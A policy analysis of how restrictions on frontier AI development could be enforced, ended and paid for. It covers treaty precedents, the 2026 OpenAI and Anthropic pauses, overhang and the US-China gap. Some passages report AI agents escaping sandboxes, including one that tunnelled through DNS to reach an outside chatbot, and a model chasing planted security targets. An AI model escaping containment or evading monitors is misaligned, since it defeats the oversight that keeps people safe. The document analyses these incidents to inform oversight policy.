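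Penalties for individuals can deter violations when company fines don't, because executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their companies' accounts and can face criminal charges if they knowingly certify false ones. Scher suggests a similar rule for AI, in which five or more employees from different divisions would sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. He expects this to cost little but thinks it wouldn't work against a highly competent cheat.

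Losing access to chips would hurt a frontier developer more than any of these fines. A regulator could bar the developer from buying more chips or, with offline licensing, let the licenses on its existing chips expire. Letting licenses expire would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so the regulator might do better to start with the chips the developer uses for research.

### Penalties for states

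No international police force can make a government comply with a treaty. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The sanctions that followed did not make it disarm. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would have the same problem, because the countries most able to break it would also be in charge of punishing violations.

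Cutting off the supply of chips would work well against most countries, which can't make advanced ones. It is a weaker threat against China, which makes some of its own and is already under American export controls. It would be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. In either country, chips already installed would keep running unless they had built-in limits.

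The remaining punishment for cheating is to restart development. In Gan's model, this threat deters cheating only if the other side believes it, and the leader will restart only if regaining its position is worth the extra danger. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader prefers to let the follower cheat. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Governments that fear AI enough to stop would therefore be wise to agree in advance on smaller penalties they would still be willing to impose, such as extra inspections or a cut in chip deliveries.

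## When and how to lift a restriction

A restriction can end in failure, when development restarts to punish a party that cheated. It can also end because the danger has passed, a set date has arrived, or one party no longer wants to be bound by it. Its drafters can make some of these endings much easier than others.

### Five kinds of exit

| Exit | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The restriction ends on a day named at the start | It ends, even if the danger remains |
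| Condition fixed at the start | It ends once developers meet a stated test | It continues, even if the danger has passed |
| Condition set later | A named body writes the test while the restriction is in force | It continues, with no test that anyone could meet |
| Renewal by vote | Members vote at intervals on whether to continue | It ends with the current term |
| Withdrawal | One party leaves after giving notice | It continues for everyone |

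Anyone who prefers the outcome in the last column can get it by stalling. If a restriction ends on a fixed date, a company that wants to resume can delay answering every request for data until then. If it ends only when a regulator accepts a test result, a nervous official can keep asking for one more test. Legislators therefore largely decide who bears the burden of proof when they choose how a restriction ends, even if they don't mean to.

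A restriction can also combine end conditions. It might end when developers pass a test, or after three years unless the legislature renews it, whichever comes first. The June order against Fable 5 had none of these conditions.

### What governments have agreed before

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how governments should end an international cap on training compute. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined, that some weaker countries haven't, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Governments would normally loosen such a cap by raising it in steps.

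He looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes. Four concern nuclear arms and missile defense (START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear ban treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty). The others are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None includes a condition for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied country may withdraw.

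Several countries have left international agreements. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, and the treaty lapsed for everyone two years later. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States has twice given notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

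Finke judges exit conditions for AI by their accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in descending order of weight. An accurate condition tracks whether the risk has fallen, even while companies and governments try to manipulate it. A condition should also preserve enough sovereignty that governments would rather stay in the agreement than cheat. If it is verifiable, there is no doubt about whether members have met it. It also helps if earlier treaties have used a similar condition.

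| Condition for loosening the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events (a member withdraws) | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
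| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Defer the condition to a later body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgment, and they aren't entirely consistent. The paper's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but its table rates it as medium. The reasons behind the grades are more useful. A fixed date scores badly on accuracy because companies can spend the last months preparing to race. If the condition is a clean incident record, anyone who wants the cap to stay can sabotage it, and a few quiet years under a cap are weak evidence of what would happen without it.

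Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is very hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a group of developers who gave testers an incentive to make the developers' AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours of work, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had used the first result as its exit test would have lifted the cap on the basis of a defense that didn't hold.

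Finke recommends putting the cap in place first and writing the exit conditions later. The agreement would run for five years. An organization created at the start would propose exit conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the members would have to approve them. If the members couldn't agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer before they accepted any limits, but he would keep the cap in force during the research.

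A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

His plan sensibly leaves the test to be written later, since no one can write it today. Its weak point is the end of the fifth year, when a government that wants to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, ending the cap. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute requires consensus to loosen anything, so under it the same government would remain bound by the cap. As a compromise, the members could agree that the cap rises by a modest, preset amount if talks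 fail. Five years is also a long wait for an agreement that lets chips accumulate, because the growing stockpile shortens the time a cheater needs to catch up.

### How the company pauses of 2026 ended

Finke hopes that AI companies will develop their conditions for releasing models into conditions that governments could use to lift a limit. The companies' own pauses in 2026 supplied little that a government could copy:

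| Pause | Scope | Length | Stated ground for restarting | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Hardened research environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, largest run | One reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
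| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, until October 1 | Gap closed, further attacks on its own defenses, flaws fixed | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Higher standards for security and alignment | Anthropic |

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped research-cluster jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each job individually, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some jobs resumed quickly under new controls. Others were still waiting on August 18, when safety and alignment work had priority for the more secure environments.

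A second reason for caution came on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. This conditional limit worked roughly as written, although OpenAI both wrote and applied it.

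OpenAI held the largest run longer than the rest while it trained smaller models and looked for evidence that they behaved well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to August 28 and says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI called the large run "planned" in its August post but wrote in its September post that it had "restarted" the run, so an outsider can't tell whether the run had begun before the hold.

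*Path to Astra* also gives some evidence about behavior. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it is weaker than it looks if Astra recognized some of the tests.

On September 20, twenty-three days after the big run restarted, another agent escaped. An internal research model was trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog post, using only stored web pages. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses (DNS) passed its queries to the outside world, and it used those queries to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had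 proved insufficient.

The new monitoring partly worked. It flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts is false. If that rule covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

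This time OpenAI named its exit conditions in advance. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI would resume once it had validated that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own defenses to find weaknesses). Teams of AI agents carried out the attacks, and they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

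Unlike the first condition, which requires a result, the second requires only that red-teaming take place, so OpenAI could meet it however badly the red-teaming went. A stricter condition would have required a new set of attackers to fail after the repairs. In its own summary, OpenAI reports finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort.

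Part of the restriction remains in place after the pause. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't specified which safeguards. The company also won't resume training the model that escaped.

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations that summer and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Unlike those pauses, its pretraining delay was not prompted by an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also built restricted computing clusters for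 its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. These are signs of real effort, but the number of issues fixed doesn't show how many remain, so it can't be the criterion for ending the delay.

Tech Trenches complains that no outsider can audit this calendar. Training schedules also slip for ordinary reasons, and a company could describe such a delay as caution. The complaint applies at least as well to OpenAI, whose posts don't give the dates on which the two-week pause began and ended. The 11 days usually quoted for the September pause are counted from the day OpenAI stopped the affected run, but it decided to pause everything else later, at some point before September 25. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which discussed the October 1 restart, appeared on October 23, too late for anyone to object.

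Both companies could resolve much of this with little effort. Anthropic could give METR's embedded team its training schedule in advance and let the team publish whether a run started when the company said it did. This would confirm the dates but would not show whether the company was ready.

### What builds up during a pause

A restriction may also end badly because unused chips, data and methods accumulate while it lasts, which is called overhang. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100 and rises by one point a month. Suppose also that safety research is most useful between 110 and 116, where models are close enough to the dangerous level for researchers to study the problem.

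| Policy | Reaches 110 | Reaches 116 | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Month 10 | Month 16 | 6 months |
| Six-month pause now, then the old speed | Month 16 | Month 22 | 6 months |
| Six-month pause now, then double speed until back on the old curve | Month 11 | Month 16 | 5 months |
| No pause, but half speed between 110 and 116 | Month 10 | Month 22 | 12 months |

In the third row, developers use their stored-up chips and methods to return to the old curve by month 12. The pause therefore doesn't delay the end of the useful range, and researchers have one month less within it.

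The second and third rows correspond to two simple models in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. In one, a pause delays capabilities by the length of the pause. In the other, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers catch up with it as soon as they can. The essay places the truth somewhere between the two but says it is unclear where. A reader suggested that a limit on compute might also push developers toward more efficient methods, which would be even more powerful once they got bigger machines. The author was skeptical because it was hard to see why companies would look for better algorithms only when they couldn't scale up. That seems right for the leading companies, which already have strong reasons to look.

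The size of the jump also depends on what the restriction stops. Suppose that each year the compute a company can afford triples, and research cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third. After a two-year halt on training, with research continuing, the next model could have 81 times as much effective compute as the last (3² × 3²). If the restriction had only capped the size of training runs, companies would already have used the better methods in their models, and lifting the cap would allow a ninefold jump.

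*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends the approach in the fourth row of the table, in which developers move slowly through the critical range instead of stopping before it and restarting. This relieves some of the pressure and gives researchers new models to study when they have learned what they can from the old ones. Research during a long halt at one level would eventually bring diminishing returns. The essay says the best policy might still include a pause, with developers slowing down on the way into the range, stopping for a while, and then continuing slowly.

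According to the essay, however, people may be unable to tell when they are in that range. Someone could also steal a dangerous model during that time. A slowdown also creates its own overhang. In the example, unrestricted developers would have reached 122 by month 22, leaving a six-point gap when the limit ends. As this gap grows, a country or company gains more by breaking the limit, and more of them can afford to. The limit should therefore loosen gradually as well.

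Amodei also prefers slowing to stopping, but mainly for other reasons. He thinks a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. Both reasons are independent of the argument from overhang.

### Three older exits

The best-known example of a restriction that ended in steps comes from biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they might create dangerous new bacteria. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to replace the moratorium with containment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines with four levels of laboratory security. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab, and a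 few experiments remained prohibited.

Researchers then tested whether the fear was justified. In a maximum-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in mice into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were very poor at infecting them with the virus. NIH loosened its guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the following years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

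This exit worked because researchers could try a dangerous experiment safely, and laboratories everywhere used much the same strain of bacteria, so they could reuse the result. An AI developer can also study a model in a sealed environment, but the result may not hold for the next model. A sealed environment is also less reliable for containing a model that can search for ways out.

The pause on gain-of-function research ended much less convincingly. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. An advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, but NIH didn't lift the pause until December 2017, when the health department adopted a review process for risky proposals. During the pause, NIH let some of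 the affected projects continue as exceptions.

The pause could end once a policy was finished, but there was no deadline for finishing it and no requirement for evidence that the research had become safer. The settlement lasted only until May 2025, when President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Finke's proposal also leaves the condition for lifting the restriction to a later body, but his five-year limit would at least force a decision.

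The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more routine procedure. It can put a drug trial on clinical hold if, for example, the trial exposes patients to an unreasonable risk or the company hasn't provided enough information to judge the risk. The hold can be partial, letting current patients continue treatment but barring the company from recruiting new ones. The FDA has to explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it won't.

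If the FDA misses that second deadline, the hold stays. By contrast, a company that applies to begin testing a new drug may generally start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The difference makes sense because a hold means someone has already found a specific problem. Of the three cases, this is the easiest to copy for AI. Regulators would list the defects, the company would respond, and the regulators would have to reply by a fixed date. But the FDA can draw on decades of experience with drug trials to judge the company's response, while an AI regulator would start with almost no comparable experience.

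### A staged exit, as an illustration

Suppose a regulator has halted all frontier training at Birch, the invented company from earlier, after the company's AI agents broke out of a test. An independent panel decides when Birch may move up a stage. All the numbers here are invented.

| Stage | What Birch may do | Test before it starts | Observation period | Return rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train offline, with runs up to a tenth the size of its largest so far | Outside attackers with access to the source code spend two weeks and find no way out | 60 days | If an agent reaches the internet, training stops again |
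| 2 | Train offline, with runs as large as its largest so far | Monitors catch all 60 violations that evaluators plant | 60 days | If staff neither clear an alert nor stop the run within 30 minutes, back to stage 1 |
| 3 | Train models with up to three times as much compute, but keep them out of AI research | The panel accepts a safety case | 90 days after training ends | If the model scores far above the forecast in the safety case, Birch locks it away and returns to stage 2 |
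| 4 | Use the new models for AI research under the ordinary rules | Evaluators find no sabotage in 1,000 trial research tasks | 180 days | If a model sabotages work or hides its reasoning, back to stage 3 |

The attackers find a hole in their first two weeks. Birch needs 12 days to fix it, and a new team of attackers then fails for two weeks, so stage 1 starts on day 40. On day 100 the monitors catch all 60 planted violations. That would be unlikely if they generally missed even 5 percent of violations, so the panel lets Birch start stage 2.

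On day 120 an alert goes off, and Birch's staff take two and a half hours to stop the run, as OpenAI's did in September. Nothing bad has happened, but Birch goes back to stage 1 for 60 days and starts stage 2 again on day 180. It finishes on day 240 instead of day 160.

The observation periods have to be longer than the time it takes to discover a hidden incident. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the Australian break-in, which is why the first two stages last 60 days. Return rules also produce false alarms. If each stage has a 5 percent chance of sending a blameless company back, the company has about a 19 percent chance of at least one such setback over four stages. Moving it back by only one stage limits the harm from that mistake. The threefold limit in stage 3 reduces the risk from overhang, because Birch can't put everything it has stored up into a single run.

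The panel would have 30 days to answer each request to move up. If the panel missed the deadline, Birch would stay where it was. The whole restriction would lapse after two years unless the panel found that the danger remained.

An 80-day penalty for one slow response gives Birch a strong reason to answer alerts quickly, but also a reason to mark them as false without checking them, so evaluators would need to see the alerts themselves rather than Birch's summary. Stage 3, the safety case, is harder to judge than the first two stages. Outsiders can test containment and monitoring by attacking them, but the safety case is about a model that doesn't exist yet.

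## Who bears the costs

While the invented company Birch works its way back through the stages, it goes on paying for chips it can't fully use. Other people lose something too, including many who have no say in the restriction. Some of these costs come at once, while others build up:

| Who pays | In the first weeks | As time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and their investors | Payments for chips they can't use as planned | Lost customers, staff and funding |
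| Chip and data center owners | Postponed orders, lower share prices | Unsold capacity, and chips that lose value |
| Firms that use AI | Almost nothing, if existing models stay available | Work that better models would have done |
| People who would gain from faster medicine or growth | Nothing visible | Lives and income lost for every day that progress arrives late |
| Smaller developers | Staff and tests needed to comply | Closure, if funding runs out |
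| Countries without a frontier industry | Almost nothing | Later access to better models |

A limit on finished models, by contrast, can affect customers immediately. When the government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 in June, customers lost access the same evening.

### Developers and their investors

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus describes in unusual detail what a slower pace could cost a developer. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Tech Trenches quotes another warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi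 interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these passages don't show how large the loss would be.

Anthropic's fixed costs are easier to see. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Reuters counted about $518 billion in future cloud and computing commitments in the September draft. thezvi puts the total in the October filing at roughly $800 billion, which is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. Customers pay for what they use, but Anthropic owes much of its infrastructure bill even if usage falls. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could therefore strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default.

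A short restriction looks affordable for Anthropic, which by thezvi's count had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. A long one could endanger the company, because it signed its contracts expecting years of rapid growth.

Maya Mikhailov, who runs the company Savvi AI, doubts that slower development would hurt sales much. She told PYMNTS (*Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*) that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". She thinks developers would make more money by selling what they already have than by spending billions on training.

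She and Anthropic could both be right, because she is counting customers and Anthropic is counting revenue. PYMNTS also cites the payments company Ramp's finding that the top 1 percent of businesses supply the vast majority of AI companies' business revenue. If those few firms want the newest models, a slowdown could leave most customers unaffected and still cost the developers a great deal of revenue. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. These customers could leave quickly if a rival kept releasing better models, but they would have less reason to leave if every developer slowed down at the same time.

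Anthropic's share price hasn't settled the question. The stock rose 7 percent on November 30, the day the company's training delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy it then. The index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported. Investors may also have been reacting to Amodei's essay, which proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

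A 7 percent move is also ordinary for this stock. It opened at $111.50 on November 19, fell as low as $73.85 on November 25 and reached $123.20 on December 3, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). It gained 8.3 percent on December 3. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that investors are still working out how to value the company.

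### Chip owners and firms that use AI

Dagens PS reports that AI shares fell sharply after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Anthropic wasn't yet listed, so the losses fell on shareholders in other companies. The owners of chips and data centers have particular reason to worry. The largest American technology companies are approaching a trillion dollars of investment, most of it funded by debt and dependent on a few AI labs as customers (aiproem, *Virtual Fireside*). Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, warned that building data centers more slowly could also reduce Anthropic's future revenue and valuation (Zoller, 2026, *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus*).

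How much chip owners lose depends on what the restriction covers. A halt on training leaves chips idle, while a cap on research compute lets developers use the same chips to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of a company's compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so it has about 2.7 times as much to sell. If several companies do this at once, prices will probably fall, but a company that sold all its extra capacity would still earn more than before unless prices fell by more than about 63 percent (1 − 19 ÷ 51).

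Firms that use AI would gain from those lower prices, so a research cap might benefit them in the first months. They would start to lose only when they needed something that existing models can't do.

### Smaller developers

American chip controls on China are a real example of a limit on inputs, though foreign rivals don't face it. Remote access to data centers abroad supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips supply another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The US government has now restricted that remote access.

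Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other businesses and probably large stockpiles of chips. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. For them, "stalling out is an existential risk", Ivan Su of the research firm Morningstar told Mint. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a source who expects the gap between Moonshot's major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas compute. One founder says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that firms that build AI into their products have barely noticed the restrictions, because few of them train their own models.

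A limit that applied to everyone would be easier on small developers in one respect, since investors couldn't move their money to an unrestricted rival. But a young company might still run out of cash before it had a product to sell.

Mandatory tests would also burden small developers more than large ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supposes that testing a model for dangerous abilities costs $25 million, about a thousandth of a $25 billion training cost. The same tests would add 10 percent for a developer that spends $250 million on training. This is the best evidence for Tech Trenches' complaint that Amodei's proposed rules would burden challengers more than Anthropic. However, a government could pay for the tests.

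### How far China is behind

The harm to the United States as a whole that politicians mention most is losing its lead over China. ChinaTalk's analysis of how much of that lead a slowdown would use up estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work closely.

The first number is based on Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark scores, in which Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the ChinaTalk article estimates that the true lead is about two months longer.

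The second number starts from compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimates, partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, that Chinese companies close about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch measured.

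ChinaTalk estimates that the benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. Chinese companies can also buy training data and practice environments a few months after American companies do, at lower prices, pick up techniques from papers and gossip, or steal models. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind a leader.

If American companies accepted a limit on inputs, ChinaTalk expects them to lose a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so even a deep cut shortens the lead by fewer months than one might expect. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months. Cutting the research share from 66 to 20 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would then take about 5.6 months off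 the lead and leave 7.4. If drafting still let China close half of the remaining gap, it would be 3.7 months behind instead of 6.5. This rough calculation assumes that old trends hold and that China's own compute doesn't catch up.

Delays in release would affect the gap differently. Suppose American companies kept developing at full speed but held each model for an extra six months of safety tests. Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen. But customers would be comparing new Chinese models with older American ones. American companies would therefore lose some sales even if the national lead held, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese rivals.

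The evidence on how much Chinese developers rely on American models is thin, and relying on them may already be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. A company can hide a model's reasoning but not the code the model writes for a customer, and rivals can train on that code and check it by running tests. If the countermeasures work, the American lead will grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American progress, so slowing American development would slow China less.

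Other analysts think the U.S. lead is much smaller. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says it has narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found Chinese models had largely erased it. A speaker in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* said Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed that the gap was smaller than people had thought and might still be shrinking.

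Part of this disagreement comes from timing. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so one strong Chinese model can close much of the measured gap until the next American release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 also points out that the usual measure looks backward, since it measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are today. Someone planning a slowdown needs a forecast of how long China would take to reach today's American level. Epoch's average over many releases is a better guide than any single model, but it still looks backward.

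The cap in the calculation above would shorten the measured lead by about 2.8 months (6.5 − 3.7). That loss is tolerable if the lead is seven months, but if the lead is two or three months, the cap would use up all or nearly all of it.

Even people who accept the larger estimate of the lead may refuse to give up any of it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing leads them to count Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier, such as abundant electricity, which can't replace missing chips. If she is right, widening the lead won't by itself persuade anyone to slow down, and supporters of pacing would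 do better to get politicians to say in advance how large a lead would be enough.

### Benefits that arrive late

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most careful case that delaying superintelligence would itself lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it still beats never launching when:

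(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The general version lets life also get better or worse:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life, before and after the launch. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

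A pacing intervention delays superintelligence rather than forbidding it, so Bostrom's models of timing matter more than the 97 percent figure. In most of them, the best delay is no more than a few years. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and useless if it is very slow. He often favors moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system.

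His argument therefore counts against a long halt now but supports a short pause later. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says that his models don't imply particular policies.

A simple calculation shows what a year's delay has to achieve. For people alive today, ignoring the value of the extra year itself, the delay is worthwhile if:

fall in the risk of catastrophe > yearly death rate × chance that the launch succeeds

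Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of a short delay because its death rate is too high for the next few years. In the model, one person in 40 dies each year, so if the risk from AI is about 20 percent, a year's delay must reduce it by about 2 percentage points (2.5% × 80%) to be worthwhile. But 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people. At that rate, a reduction of 0.6 points is enough. The model's rate fits people's average remaining lifespan, but it is about three times the actual rate for the next few years because so many people are young.

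Lifland estimates that Amodei's legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If every later benefit were delayed by 60 days, up to 10 million people would die whom superintelligence might have saved. Reducing risk by about a tenth of a percentage point would outweigh those deaths. The delay would matter even if clinical trials were slow, because the trials would start later too. It would cause fewer deaths if doctors, factories or regulators, rather than AI, were holding up new treatments.

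The main reply is that a short delay harms future generations very little, while extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom deliberately left them out, and in his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that the best timing overall depends on factors the paper doesn't cover. Someone who gives future people much weight will accept longer delays, although governments seldom give them that much weight. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, far below 97 percent. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

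Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom also recommends a pause, so in practice they disagree mostly about when to pause and how much each month of pausing would improve safety. If researchers can make current models much safer, the case for slowing now is strong even by Bostrom's reasoning.

Bostrom's approach also implies that delay harms some people more than others. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safe one. A healthy 25-year-old could wait ten years for a safer system at little personal risk, but many 80-year-olds could not. Few of the people who would gain most from an earlier launch have any influence over American AI policy, and people in poor countries have almost none.

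### Ways of sharing the burden

A government can't remove all these costs, but it can move some of them and reduce others:

| Scheme | Who gives up most | Willingness to comply | Pressure to lift the limit early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage cap for everyone | Developers with few customers | Leaders keep their rank, so they can accept it | From challengers, as their money runs out |
| Stricter cap for larger developers | The leaders | High among challengers, low among leaders | From the leaders, immediately |
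| Redirecting compute to customers | Developers that live on investors' money | Good while customers pay | Low until demand for existing models runs out |
| Compensation | Taxpayers | Good if violators lose the money | From whoever controls the budget, growing every month |
| Shared access to existing models | The leaders, who give up some sales | Wins support outside the industry | Lower among users and other countries |

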